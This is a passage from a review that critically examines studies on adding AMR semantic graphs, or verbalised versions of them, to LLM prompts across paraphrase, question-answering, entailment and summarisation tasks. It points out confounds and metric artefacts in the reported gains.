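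The counts also help interpret the borderline results in the first table. The gain on text-to-SQL comes from roughly 397 improvements and 348 losses. If improvements and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7 or 8% of the time. Event extraction had 242 improvements and 583 losses, a split that would almost never occur by chance, so the evidence of harm there is stronger than a p-value of 0.03 suggests.

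### Predicting when the graph helps

GPT-4 would get 16% more of the PAWS pairs right if its prompt included the graph only for pairs where the graph helps. Jin and colleagues looked for ways to predict which pairs those are.

They first measured 143 features of each example, such as its number of adjectives, and calculated how strongly each feature correlates with the graph's effect on the score. All the correlations were close to 0, which would mean no linear relationship. The strongest was −0.063, for the number of named entities, so the graph's effect tended to be slightly worse on examples with more names. Squaring that correlation shows that the number of named entities accounts for 0.4% of the variation in the graph's effect. The strongest positive correlation was 0.039, for the frequency of adjectives.

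These weak correlations may be poor evidence about the effect of names or adjectives themselves, because Jin and colleagues pooled all five datasets. The graph did the most harm on PubMed45, whose sentences are full of protein names like "B-Raf" and mutation codes like "V600E". Names and digits would therefore correlate with harm in the pooled data even if they had no effect within any one dataset.

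The graph helped on about 10% of examples, and they then trained classifiers to predict which ones. Random guessing scored 16.1 F1. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 32.7 using the linguistic features, and BERT reached 33.8 using the text. When BERT predicted that the graph would help, it was right one time in four.

That is twice the score of random guessing, but pooling inflates this result as well. In the table above, the graph helped with about 16% of PAWS and translation examples and at most 5% of the others. A classifier that recognised only the dataset, and answered "helps" for every PAWS and translation example, would score about 27. Most of BERT's advantage over chance could therefore come from recognising the dataset. The words with the most influence on the classifier's predictions included "what", "how", "said" and "says". Jin and colleagues interpret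 these words as signs of sentences with several clauses, but they are also typical of database questions and news reports.

Another weakness of the classifiers is that they treat "hurt" and "unchanged" as a single category. They may have learned to spot examples on which GPT-4's answer is uncertain and could change either way, which would not tell anyone when to add a graph.

Jin and colleagues suggest that the predictions are poor either because the classifiers need more data or because many of the changes are noise. The second explanation seems quite likely. Suppose a model is unsure about 40% of the pairs and guesses at random on those. Any change to the prompt, even an irrelevant one, would then turn about 10% of all answers from wrong to right and another 10% from right to wrong, and no classifier could predict which. An experimenter could measure this noise by rewording the text-only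 prompt and counting how many answers change. The study has no such control, so some of the 16% may have nothing to do with AMR. Noise would not explain the net loss on PAWS, though, since it should help as often as it hurts.

### The swan song

One kind of failure does have a plausible mechanism. An idiom means something different from its parts, and AMR often encodes the parts. Jin and colleagues give the example "Her swan song disappointed her fans", which has this graph:

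```
(d / disappoint-01
   :ARG0 (s / song
      :mod (w / swan)
      :poss (h / she))
   :ARG1 (f / fan
      :poss h))
```

The role :poss marks the owner, so the graph describes a song that is hers and has something to do with a swan. The model has to compare the sentence with two others. "Her bird song disappointed her fans" is not a paraphrase, but its graph is identical except that "bird" replaces "swan". "Her final performance disappointed her fans" is a paraphrase, and its graph looks quite different:

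```
(d / disappoint-01
   :ARG0 (p / perform-02
      :ARG0 (h / she)
      :mod (l / final))
   :ARG1 (f / fan
      :poss h))
```

Each graph has ten triples. The swan graph shares nine with the bird graph and seven with the performance graph, so the wrong candidate has the higher Smatch score, 0.9 compared with 0.7. The wording is misleading in the same way, since "swan song" looks more like "bird song" than like "final performance", but GPT-4's training data presumably includes many ordinary uses of the idiom. With the AMRCoT prompt, GPT-4 is told to compare the graphs, which don't contain the idiomatic meaning.

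To test whether this happens generally, Jin and colleagues built two sets of paraphrase questions around idioms and slang. Each original sentence has one rewording that keeps the meaning and one that takes the expression literally. For the first set, they took idioms from an existing collection and parsed the sentences automatically. Adding graphs lowered GPT-4's score by 6.63 points from 86.83 (p = 0.001). For the second, they took sentences with handwritten graphs and had GPT-3.5 write the rewordings and edit the graphs to match. The score fell by 8.78 points from 77.69, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

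Both losses are more than twice the loss on PAWS, so idioms probably make the graph more harmful. But PAWS differs from these sets in many other ways, which could also explain the gap. A better control would use the same sentences with the idioms replaced by literal phrases.

Later work supports part of the mechanism. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) studied entailment with GPT-4o and found that sentences with the same meaning often had very different graphs, which led the model to reject entailments that held. "Swan song" and "final performance" are one such pair. The problem seems to extend beyond idioms to any two wordings of the same meaning that AMR represents differently.

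### Repeats on later models

The closest repeat comes from Chudoba, Wiktorski and Alyaev (2025), in *Revisiting Structured Representation Use in LLM*. They reused Jin and colleagues' prompts for three of the tasks and added AgNews, where the model sorts news items into four topics. They tested five newer models on 500 examples per task. These are the changes in score when AMRCoT replaced the text-only prompt:

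| Model | Translation | PAWS | Event extraction | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.3 | −5.0 | −14.0 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −12.2 | −5.0 | +9.2 | +6.8 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −0.5 | −2.8 | +1.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.9 | +4.6 | −5.4 | +3.6 |
| Granite-3.3 2B | −3.2 | −0.8 | −19.4 | −0.4 |

Scores fell in 15 of the 20 comparisons, including all five for translation. With only 500 examples, a score near 80% has a margin of error of about ±3.5 points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The graphs may also have been poor. GPT-4o-mini wrote them after seeing three examples, and Chudoba and colleagues checked that the notation was well formed but not that the graphs matched the meaning of the text.

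In *SR-LLM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem by taking the graphs for all five original tasks from Jin and colleagues. When they added AMR to the prompts of the open model Llama 3.1 70B, without training it, every score fell. Scores fell by 7.7 points on PAWS, 15.1 on event extraction and 4.5 on text-to-SQL, where GPT-4 had made a small gain.

Part of the harm comes from the prompt rather than the graph. Chudoba and colleagues also tried a prompt that puts the graph in a separate code block and tells the model to ignore irrelevant context. On event extraction, AMRCoT had lowered scores by an average of 5.7 points across the five models, but with the new prompt they averaged 6.3 points above the text-only prompt. GPT-4.1-nano's loss of 12.2 points on translation shrank to 0.1. The new prompt did not help everywhere, and on news topics the average was 3.0 points below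 text-only. Some of the gains may also come from the instruction to ignore irrelevant context, which the text-only prompt did not include. Because changing the prompt moved the event extraction average by 12 points, these results are weak evidence about graphs in general.

In a small check on prompt style, Jin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two worked examples and tested it on 200 PAWS pairs. It scored 63.67 with graphs and 63.92 with text only. They also tried handwritten graphs on a small name-recognition task and found no clear advantage over parser output. Neither check covers a model trained to use AMR or one that builds the graph itself while reasoning.

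The newest models in these repeats, GPT-4.1-nano and gpt-oss-20B, are small models from 2025. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on a leading model of 2026. Nguyen and colleagues, writing in September 2026, still rely on Jin and colleagues for the effect of AMR on frozen models, and present their own fine-tuning results as extending that finding.

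## Prompting experiments on question answering, entailment and summarisation

Most of the inputs in Jin and colleagues' experiment were a sentence or two long. The earlier systems that gained from AMR often worked on whole documents or conversations, so graphs might also help frozen models only on longer texts. Raut and colleagues tested frozen models on question answering, entailment and summarisation, and concluded that graphs usually hurt on short texts and can help on long ones. Their scores support the first claim well. The second depends on one result for one model, and that result probably has more to do with answer format than with text length.

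### The models and the prompts

Raut and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and the smaller Phi-3-mini, all compressed to 8-bit precision to save memory. They tested each model with no worked examples and then with three, and on most tasks they also tested one model with five. They tested only Llama on HotpotQA and DocNLI because the other two models could not handle such long prompts efficiently. They ran the conditions five times, changing the random seed or the set of examples, and cut off each answer at its first line break.

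Their text-plus-graph prompt adds only the graphs and a note that the model may use them. This isolates the effect of the graphs better than Jin and colleagues' test on PAWS, where the graph prompt also included an instruction for GPT-4 to explain before deciding.

A mismatch between prompts can easily produce a false result. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes an example from work on knowledge graphs, where written-out facts from the graph seemed to interfere with answering questions that needed several steps. The prompt with the facts told the model to use only those facts, while the prompt without them let it answer from memory. When both prompts had the strict instruction, the facts helped on questions of one, two and three steps, and the result for four steps was inconclusive.

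### Questions about a paragraph

On SQuAD 2.0, adding the graph lowered the F1 score in all seven comparisons.

| Model | Examples | Text only | Text plus graph | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 55 | 49 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 59 | 52 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 59 | 49 | 26 |
| Phi-3 | 0 | 46 | 38 | 20 |
| Phi-3 | 3 | 47 | 40 | 22 |
| Mistral | 0 | 35 | 27 | 17 |
| Mistral | 3 | 51 | 49 | 41 |

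The models still received the whole paragraph, so the graph must have interfered, either by distracting them from the text or by contradicting it.

With three examples, Llama scored 48 from the graph alone, 11 points below its score from the text, so it could clearly extract some information from the notation. The result suggests that the graph mostly repeated what Llama could already read in the paragraph, but it doesn't show that Llama followed the graph's roles. Many SQuAD answers are names, dates or numbers, which AMR keeps, so a model can often find the answer by looking for a name near the question's main words.

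The drop from 48 to 26 with five examples is strange, since the text-only score did not change. Raut and colleagues averaged over five different sets of examples, so one unlucky set can't explain the drop, and they offer no reason for it. Five examples without any plain text make a very long block of notation, which may be more than a compressed 8-billion-parameter model can handle.

Another possible cause is AMR's numbered roles, which mean little without the frame lexicon. For this reason, Li, Abrougui and colleagues replaced AMR with FrameNet in *Sem-G-RAG, combiner sémantique symbolique à base de graphes et LLM* (2026). FrameNet is a lexicon of typical situations whose roles have names such as Helper and Goal. The researchers wrote the FrameNet graphs in PENMAN notation, placed each directly after its sentence and tested the prompts on 600 questions from SQuAD 1.1, the version without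 unanswerable questions.

Adding these graphs did not significantly improve the answers, and replacing the text with them made the answers much worse. The graphs took up about twice as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as the text. When Li and colleagues kept only the frames that mention a name from the question, the graphs became much shorter and the results did not change significantly. Readable role names therefore weren't enough to make a graph useful for this kind of question.

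### Entailment labels and stray answers

On SNLI, when the prompt contained no examples, adding the graph raised Phi-3's macro F1 from 27 to 39 but lowered its accuracy. Raut and colleagues count the F1 gain as a noticeable improvement and report the accuracy in their appendix.

| Examples | Measure | Text only | Text plus graph | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy | 77 | 67 | 50 |
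| 0 | Macro F1 | 27 | 39 | 25 |
| 3 | Accuracy | 82 | 79 | 52 |
| 3 | Macro F1 | 80 | 79 | 52 |
| 5 | Accuracy | 83 | 76 | 55 |
| 5 | Macro F1 | 82 | 76 | 55 |

In the first text-only column, accuracy on SNLI is 77% but macro F1 is 27. SNLI's three labels are about equally common, so a model with 77% accuracy should have a macro F1 above 70. The two figures can't both be right if the F1 is averaged over only those three labels.

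The most likely explanation is that Phi-3 sometimes answered with something other than the bare label, such as "Entailment." with a full stop. By default, common software for calculating macro F1 treats every distinct answer as another label. Each stray label has an F1 of zero and lowers the average, even if it occurs only once. If the three real labels averaged 78 and the model also produced six stray ones, the macro F1 would be 3 × 78 / 9 = 26, close to the reported 27. With the graph, about two stray labels would be enough to give 39.

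If this explanation is right, the graph made Phi-3's answers follow the label format more closely but also made more of them wrong. Raut and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch between accuracy and macro F1, but the scores with examples fit this explanation. When the prompt includes three examples, which show the model exactly what a label looks like, the two measures nearly agree. With three or more examples, the text-only prompt is best on both.

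Llama's zero-shot scores have the same pattern. Its macro F1 rose from 8 to 15 with the graph, while its accuracy fell from 47 to 42. With three examples, its accuracy was 56 with or without the graph, and its macro F1 rose from 52 to 54. Mistral had no zero-shot gain, and with three examples the graph cut its accuracy from 52 to 34 and its macro F1 from 54 to 20. These lower scores are close to what a model would get by giving every pair the same label.

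### Summaries of chats

The most prominent positive result is on SAMSum, where adding the graph to a prompt without examples raised the cosine similarity between Llama's summaries and the human ones from 66 to 76. Scores varied little between seeds, so random variation between runs doesn't explain a gap this large.

| Model | Examples | Text only | Text plus graph | Graph only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
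| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 66 | 76 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 3 | 78 | 79 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5 | 78 | 79 | 67 |
| Llama 3.1 | fine-tuned | 75 | 76 | – |
| Phi-3 | 0 | 71 | 70 | 59 |
| Phi-3 | 3 | 72 | 70 | 55 |
| Mistral | 0 | 76 | 77 | 66 |
| Mistral | 3 | 80 | 77 | 66 |

Llama's zero-shot score of 66 from the text alone is a surprisingly low baseline. It is the lowest of the three models, although Llama was the best of them at answering questions. Mistral scored 76 from the text alone, the same as Llama with the graph.

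Three worked examples raised Llama's text-only score to 78, a bigger gain than adding the graph had produced. The examples came from other chats, so they contained no information about the one being summarised, but they showed what a SAMSum summary looks like, usually a sentence or two about who is doing what. Llama could apparently already follow the conversation, and mainly lacked examples of what to write.

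Cutting each answer at the first line break could have made this problem worse. If Llama began with "Here is a summary of the conversation:" and put the summary on the next line, the metric would score only the introduction. The graph may have changed how often Llama did this. Counting such openings in the zero-shot answers would settle the question, as would testing a text-only prompt that asks for one plain paragraph.

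The gain from adding the graph mostly disappears when the model is given examples. The 90% confidence intervals for the text-only and text-plus-graph prompts overlap. With the graph, cosine similarity is one point higher, as is BLEU with three examples, but ROUGE-1 falls from 42 to 41 and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest common sequence of words, falls from 34 to 32. Fine-tuning, which also teaches the model the format, leaves a one-point difference (75 against 76).

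The results for the other two models support the claim no better. Phi-3 did slightly worse with the graph in both comparisons. Adding the graph raised Mistral's score by one point when the prompt had no examples and lowered it by three when it had them. Raut and colleagues suggest that AMR helps larger and newer models more, but Llama is the only model in the study that fits this description, and it is barely larger than Mistral.

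Llama's score of 79 from the graph alone, with three examples, is harder to dismiss because it equals the best score Llama reached with the text. Llama's ROUGE-1 was also only a point lower from the graph alone than from the text alone. The metrics may miss errors about who did what, but Llama could clearly get the gist of a chat from PENMAN notation.

### Whether graphs help with long texts

Raut and colleagues attribute the SAMSum gain to length, arguing that AMR helps a model keep track of key information in long texts, especially dialogues. But SAMSum's chats average only roughly a hundred words. The SQuAD 1.1 paragraphs that Li and colleagues used average 138 tokens, and SQuAD 2.0 draws on the same paragraphs. The graph therefore helped on one task and hurt on another, though their texts were about the same length.

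HotpotQA is a better test because each prompt contains ten documents, but Llama did no better with the graphs than without them. Raut and colleagues attribute this to the individual documents being short. A HotpotQA prompt contains ten small graphs, whereas a SAMSum prompt contains one graph for a whole conversation.

But a HotpotQA document is a single paragraph, often about as long as a SAMSum chat, so the size of each graph can't be the main difference. A more promising version of their explanation is that the graphs aren't connected. If two documents mention the same person, the person appears as two unrelated nodes, and the model has to make the link itself. Two-step questions usually test that link. AMR-SG, the system that selected science facts, avoided this problem by merging its graphs at shared concepts. Merging the ten HotpotQA graphs in the same way would test this explanation.

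Llama also had to answer without writing out its reasoning, because Raut and colleagues expected chain-of-thought prompting to work well only with larger models. A reasoning model, which is trained to write long chains of intermediate steps, might connect the separate graphs better. No published study seems to have tested one on multi-step questions with and without AMR.

The DocNLI results provide little evidence either way. Llama's best zero-shot macro F1 was 20, from the graph alone. The test examples have eight contradictions for every five entailments, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score about 38. Llama was probably giving many answers that did not match either label, as on SNLI. With three examples, the text-only prompt scored highest, at 51, but random guessing would score about 49. With five examples, text-only and graph-only scores fell while text-plus-graph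 scores rose. Raut and colleagues say these results don't fit the trend on their other long-context tasks.

Kang, Vartampetian and colleagues (2025), in *GETALP@AutoMin 2025*, worked with long texts, answering 130 questions about eight meetings from a collection whose transcripts average 7,000 words. Their system retrieved sentences that seemed relevant to the question, added the sentence before and after each, and passed them all to Llama 3.1 8B. They also parsed the retrieved sentences into AMR and had the model rewrite the graphs as plain English, so unfamiliar notation should not have been an obstacle.

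| Input | Human score | Automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 5.65 | 4.09 |
| Text plus verbalised graph | 5.55 | 3.35 |
| Verbalised graph only | 3.94 | 2.46 |

These scores are averages on a scale from 0 to 10. Another language model produced the automatic scores by comparing each answer with a reference. The first two inputs did not differ significantly in either set of scores, and the graph alone did worst. When the task called for answers in Czech, there were no significant differences among the three inputs.

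In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the graph led to nine better answers and six worse ones on the 45 questions that ask who did something, where a record of roles ought to help most. They report this as a notable improvement, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. On the other 85 questions, the graph led to nine better answers and 15 worse ones.

The system is a limited test of whether graphs help with long inputs, because retrieval reduces the 7,000-word transcript to a set of excerpts before Llama sees it. Still, the graphs didn't help Llama use those excerpts, and Nguyen and colleagues later found no benefit on news summarisation and three other multi-sentence tasks, even after fine-tuning. These results don't rule out a benefit on very long inputs, but the only evidence for one comes from Llama's zero-shot summaries of short chats.

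### GPT-4o and the pull towards "no"

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a much stronger model, and found a gain that is harder to explain by format. They asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, so neutral and contradiction both count as "no". Their prompt did not explain what AMR is. They used about 10,000 pairs from MNLI and 30,000 from HANS.

| Input | MNLI, no examples | MNLI, five examples | HANS, no examples | HANS, five examples |
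|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Text plus graph | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Graph only | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.67 |

Adding the graph lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 16 points on MNLI and raised it by five points on HANS. Both effects remained when the prompt included five examples.

Min and colleagues explain both results by saying that the graph biases GPT-4o towards answering "no". When the prompt contained no examples, adding the graph produced 2,274 more "no" answers on MNLI and 1,759 more on HANS. If every changed answer went from "yes" to "no", the accuracy figures imply that about 1,900 of the extra answers on MNLI were wrong and about 1,600 of those on HANS were right.

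In HANS, the hypothesis uses almost only words from the premise, so a careless reader will say "yes" too often. A bias towards answering "no" corrects many of those errors. In MNLI, a hypothesis that follows from the premise may use quite different words, and the same bias leads GPT-4o to wrongly reject it.

The bias toward "no" also makes GPT-4o's graph-only score of 0.68 on MNLI less impressive. A program that always answered "no" would score about 0.65, because about 35% of the pairs are entailments. On HANS, the bias can't explain all of the 12-point drop in accuracy with the graph alone. GPT-4o gave only 1,393 more "no" answers, which could account for fewer than five of those points.

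Min and colleagues attribute the bias to differences between the AMR graphs of similar sentences. One MNLI premise says that everything you're looking for is available in shopping malls, without moving your car. The hypothesis is "Everything can be found inside a shopping mall." The premise's graph uses look-01 and available-02, while the hypothesis's graph uses find-01 and possible-01. Their similarity is only 27.7 out of 100 on Smatch++, a refined version of Smatch. A model that compares such different graphs may conclude that the hypothesis does not follow.

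Smatch also suits entailment poorly because it is symmetric. The premise in this example mentions a car and an invitation to enter, but neither is needed to infer the hypothesis. Extra details in a premise lower the Smatch score without making the hypothesis any less certain.

Min and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's answers follow graph similarity too closely. They used logistic regression, which models the odds of a "no". In outline, their model is

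$$\log \frac{P(\text{no})}{1-P(\text{no})} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 s + \beta_2 m + \beta_3\, s m$$

where s is the Smatch++ similarity of the two graphs, and m is 1 for GPT-4o's answers and 0 for the correct labels. The coefficient β₃ measures how much more strongly similarity is related to GPT-4o's answers than to the correct ones. It came out at −0.042, with a p-value below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. If s runs from 0 to 100, a 10-point drop in similarity multiplies the odds of a "no" from GPT-4o by an extra factor of e^0.42, or about 1.5, beyond what the correct labels justify.

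This fits their account but does not prove it. Sentences with similar graphs usually also share many words, and models are known to rely on shared words when they judge entailment, so GPT-4o's text-only answers might show a similar relationship. The regression compares GPT-4o's answers with the correct labels, but testing the account requires comparing its answers with and without the graph.

Min and colleagues also call the differences that the graph magnifies surface-level, and conclude that the HANS gain does not come from better semantic reasoning. This is too strong for at least some HANS pairs. In the pair about the doctor and the actor, the graphs differ in who paid whom, which is a real difference in meaning. GPT-4o may have used the roles correctly on pairs like this while also giving too much weight to differences in general.

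A control that gave GPT-4o only a list of each graph's concepts, without the relations, could separate these possibilities. The doctor and actor sentences have the same concepts, so their lists would be identical. If GPT-4o improved as much on such pairs with the lists as with the graphs, the roles could not be responsible. Results for each sentence pattern would also help, because HANS has 30 patterns with 1,000 examples each, and a large change on two or three of them could produce the whole gain of about 1,500 answers.

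Min and colleagues also grouped the MNLI pairs by the combined word count of premise and hypothesis and compared the three inputs in each group. With text plus graph, accuracy rose slightly for pairs longer than 80 words, but it stayed below the text-only accuracy at most lengths. The graph-only prompt was no more robust on longer pairs. Few MNLI pairs are longer than 80 words, so the scores for the longest groups are uncertain.

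## Rewriting the graph as sentences, code or a hint

Frozen models usually did worse when researchers added PENMAN notation to their prompts. If the unfamiliar notation is the cause, presenting the same relations in a more familiar form should improve the answers. Researchers have tried plain sentences, triples and Python code, and one group only told the model to use the structure, without supplying it.

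Notation alone can make a problem harder. *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength* (2026) compares English and abstract-notation versions of a task about personal relations. Language models averaged 95.1% in English and 79.7% in the notation, and people dropped from 85.0% to 74.0%. However, the notation in that task replaces the English, while most AMR prompts keep the original sentence.

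### From a graph to short sentences

Zhang and colleagues blamed the notation for the losses that Jin and colleagues had found. Their remedy, the training-free version of SR-LLM, rewrites the graph in English before the model reads it. Their example is "John saw a dog":

```
(s / see-01
   :ARG0 (p / person
      :name (n / name :op1 "John"))
   :ARG1 (d / dog))
```

A program splits the graph into triples and replaces the variables with concepts. It then turns each triple into a rough sentence, using a fixed template for each role and a dictionary of concepts. Finally, GPT-4o mini polishes the rough sentences. The triple that records who did the seeing changes like this:

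| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take a triple from the graph | (s, :ARG0, p) |
| Replace variables with concepts | (see-01, :ARG0, person) |
| Fill in the template for :ARG0 | "person is the doer of the action view" |
| Polish | "One person saw something." |

"View" is the dictionary's translation of see-01. The other triples produce "person's name is name", "name is the property in John" and "dog is the object of view". After polishing, two more sentences follow the one in the table, giving the person's name as John and identifying the thing he saw as a dog. To reduce invented details, Zhang and colleagues generate several versions, choose one by vote and add it to the prompt alongside the original sentence.

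Systems that retrieve facts from knowledge graphs often turn them into text similarly. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)* (2025) separates methods that use fixed rules from methods that have a model write the text. SR-LLM uses both, and its use of a model to write text affects how its results should be interpreted.

### Scores on ten datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini on ten tasks, five of them from Jin and colleagues. The other five were SNLI, news topic classification, recognizing names, sentiment classification, and WiC, where the model judges whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Most of the test sets have thousands of examples.

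Their main scores are averages across AMR, syntax trees and first-order logic, so "raw" and "verbalised" in this table cover all three. The average changes are only a rough summary because they combine F1 with BLEU.

| Model | PAWS, text only | PAWS, raw | PAWS, verbalised | Average change, raw | Average change, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.59 | 36.41 | 44.77 | −3.2 | +2.9 |
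| GPT-3.5 | 56.94 | 56.10 | 57.97 | −2.1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.80 | 73.50 | 76.48 | −3.3 | −0.1 |

The verbalised version beat the raw one in all 30 comparisons. Compared with text only, it improved Llama's scores on all ten tasks, GPT-3.5's on eight and GPT-4o mini's on four. For GPT-4o mini, translating the structure into English removed most of the harm but added no benefit.

AMR on its own did slightly better than the three-way average. With verbalised AMR, Llama's PAWS score rose by 4.2 points and its average over the ten tasks by 3.5. Verbalised AMR also helped when Zhang and colleagues combined it with other prompting methods. It added 5.5 points on PAWS with tree-of-thoughts prompting, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, and 2.4 points when the model reviewed its own answers.

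Some of Llama's baselines are suspiciously low, though. Its text-only accuracy on SNLI was 24.6%, when random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, yet in the same paper it scored 87.2% on RTE, another entailment dataset. It also scored below chance on WiC, a two-label task, with 41.2%.

The cause may be the way the SNLI prompts in an earlier version of the paper number the labels. One prompt tells the model to answer 1 for entailment, 2 for contradiction and 3 for neutral. Another uses 0, 1 and 2 in the same order. A common release of SNLI instead uses 0 for entailment, 1 for neutral and 2 for contradiction. Unless Zhang and colleagues corrected for these differences when scoring, a model's correct answer could be marked wrong.

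An unclear answer format could also create false gains. In the example prompt, GPT-4o mini numbers the sentences of each verbalised graph from 0, which might make Llama more likely to number its labels from 0 too. But that would not explain the gain on text-to-SQL, where Llama has to write a query and its score rose from 24.8 to 29.5 with verbalised AMR.

Better evidence comes from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks on which most of Llama's baselines look normal. Llama averaged 83.1 with text only, 80.9 with raw AMR and 85.2 with verbalised AMR, which raised all eight scores. The earlier version of the paper also reports gains on five tasks for OLMo, a model with public training data. OLMo's PAWS score fell from 61.5 to 57.7 with raw structure and rose to 65.4 with verbalised structure.

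### Help from the polishing model

The sentences Llama reads draw on both the graph and the original sentence, because GPT-4o mini receives the original in its polishing prompt, with instructions to rewrite the rough sentences based on it. These results therefore give weaker support than they seem to for the view that notation is the problem.

In the example about John, AMR leaves out tense and the dictionary has changed "see" to "view", yet the polished text uses "saw". In another example, the sentence is "Four adults eat while sitting on a tile floor." Its graph wrongly makes the sitting :ARG1 of eat-01, the role for what is eaten. The polished description reads "Each adult is sitting while they eat", so GPT-4o mini has corrected the error by consulting the sentence.

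A weaker model might therefore gain from GPT-4o mini's interpretation of the sentence rather than from AMR. This would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 improved, while the stronger GPT-4o mini had no average gain when it answered from its own polished sentences. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to stronger models needing less structural help, and the scores fit that explanation equally well. Having Llama polish its own rough sentences would help separate the two explanations.

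The published version of the paper includes a partial check. Zhang and colleagues replaced the verbalised graph in Llama's prompt with one, two or three paraphrases of each sentence, written by GPT-4o mini.

| Added to the text | PAWS | Event extraction | Text-to-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.59 | 24.35 | 24.80 |
| One paraphrase | 41.37 | 24.43 | 25.05 |
| Two paraphrases | 41.54 | 24.14 | 24.90 |
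| Three paraphrases | 41.95 | 24.53 | 24.98 |
| Verbalised AMR | 45.75 | 28.37 | 29.48 |

The paraphrases changed scores on the ten tasks by at most 0.7 points. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that any rewording by a stronger model would help Llama.

It doesn't show that the graph was necessary, because a paraphrase can be as complex as the original sentence, while a verbalised graph splits the sentence into short statements with one relation each. In the paper's example, "America is the best place to live, because it's better than any other country" becomes "America is the top place to live, as it surpasses all other countries." GPT-4o mini could write short statements without a graph. For a PAWS question about flights from New York to Florida, these could be "The flights leave from New York. The flights arrive in Florida."

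Zhang and colleagues did not test a control in which GPT-4o mini writes short statements from the sentence alone, about as many as the verbalised graph contains. If these statements helped Llama as much as the verbalised graph did, breaking the sentence into parts would be the useful step and AMR would be unnecessary. If the verbalised graph helped more, the parser would have contributed something.

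### A less successful repeat

Chudoba and colleagues, a team in Norway, reimplemented the method for their test of five models on four tasks. They had to write most of the prompts themselves because Zhang and colleagues had published only the one for SNLI. These are the changes in score when they added verbalised AMR to the text:

| Model | Translation | PAWS | Event extraction | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
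| GPT-4o-mini | −4.8 | −1.6 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −3.4 | −0.4 | +21.6 | +4.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.2 | +5.8 | −14.6 | +0.8 |
| Granite-3.3 2B | −8.9 | +5.8 | −5.2 | −6.4 |

Scores fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons. The verbalised graph beat the raw graph in only 11 of 20, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported that it did so in every comparison. The exception was PAWS, where the verbalised graph beat the raw graph for all five models. The two smallest models also beat their text-only scores there by 5.8 points, which fits the claim that weaker models benefit most, but the same two models got worse on event extraction.

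The translation results conflict most clearly. With verbalised structure, GPT-4o mini's BLEU score fell by 0.04 points in Zhang and colleagues' test and by 4.8 points in this one. Differences in the prompts or the graphs could explain the gap, but neither paper tests this.

Chudoba and colleagues then removed the last two steps of the method, so that the model read triples such as (see-01, :ARG0, person) instead of sentences. Averaged over the five models, the triples scored about three points higher than the sentences on translation and event extraction. The sentences were ahead by less than one point on PAWS and by up to three on news topics. This suggests that unfamiliar notation isn't the whole problem, because plain English should be the most familiar format and would then have scored higher on every task.

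### Triples and Python code

Chudoba and colleagues suggest that models need a structure they have seen often in training, which need not be English. Computer code makes up about 4.5 to 5% of the training data for some well-known models, while AMR is rare. They therefore compared AMR with two other formats. RDF, a web standard for data about things and their relations, uses subject-relation-object triples. Their other format is Python code that represents entities and relations as objects. For "John saw a dog", the code might look like this:

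```
john = Entity("John")
dog = Entity("dog")
Relation(source=john, type="saw", target=dog)
```

GPT-4o-mini wrote all three representations. The table gives the average change from the text-only score across the five models, using the prompt that puts the structure in a code block and tells the model to ignore irrelevant context.

| Format | Translation | PAWS | Event extraction | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
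| AMR | −0.3 | +0.3 | +6.3 | −3.0 |
| RDF | −0.3 | +2.0 | +13.5 | −0.4 |
| Python | −0.3 | +1.0 | +12.6 | −1.9 |

RDF and Python did better than AMR on the three classification tasks, but only event extraction shows a large benefit over text alone. The results for each model on that task are the main support for the claim that weak baselines gain most:

| Model | Text only | AMR | RDF | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
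| Granite-3.3 2B | 38.6 | 59.6 | 64.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.6 | 68.0 | 76.2 | 67.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.2 | 63.8 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.8 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 72.4 | 71.8 | 71.2 | 69.8 |

The gains shrink as the text-only score rises, but that score is a poor guide to a model's capability, since the tiny Qwen model starts almost ten points above GPT-4o-mini. On news topics, Granite is again one of the weaker models, yet all three formats lowered its score by 9 to 10 points. It is safer to conclude that unusually low scores on event extraction rose.

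The metric may exaggerate the rise. Chudoba and colleagues call these scores F1, but every classification score in their results is a multiple of 0.2, as accuracy on 500 examples would be. Accuracy can jump when a model chooses the most common label more often. Their paper doesn't give scores for each label, so it's hard to tell whether the models became better at assigning roles to the molecules.

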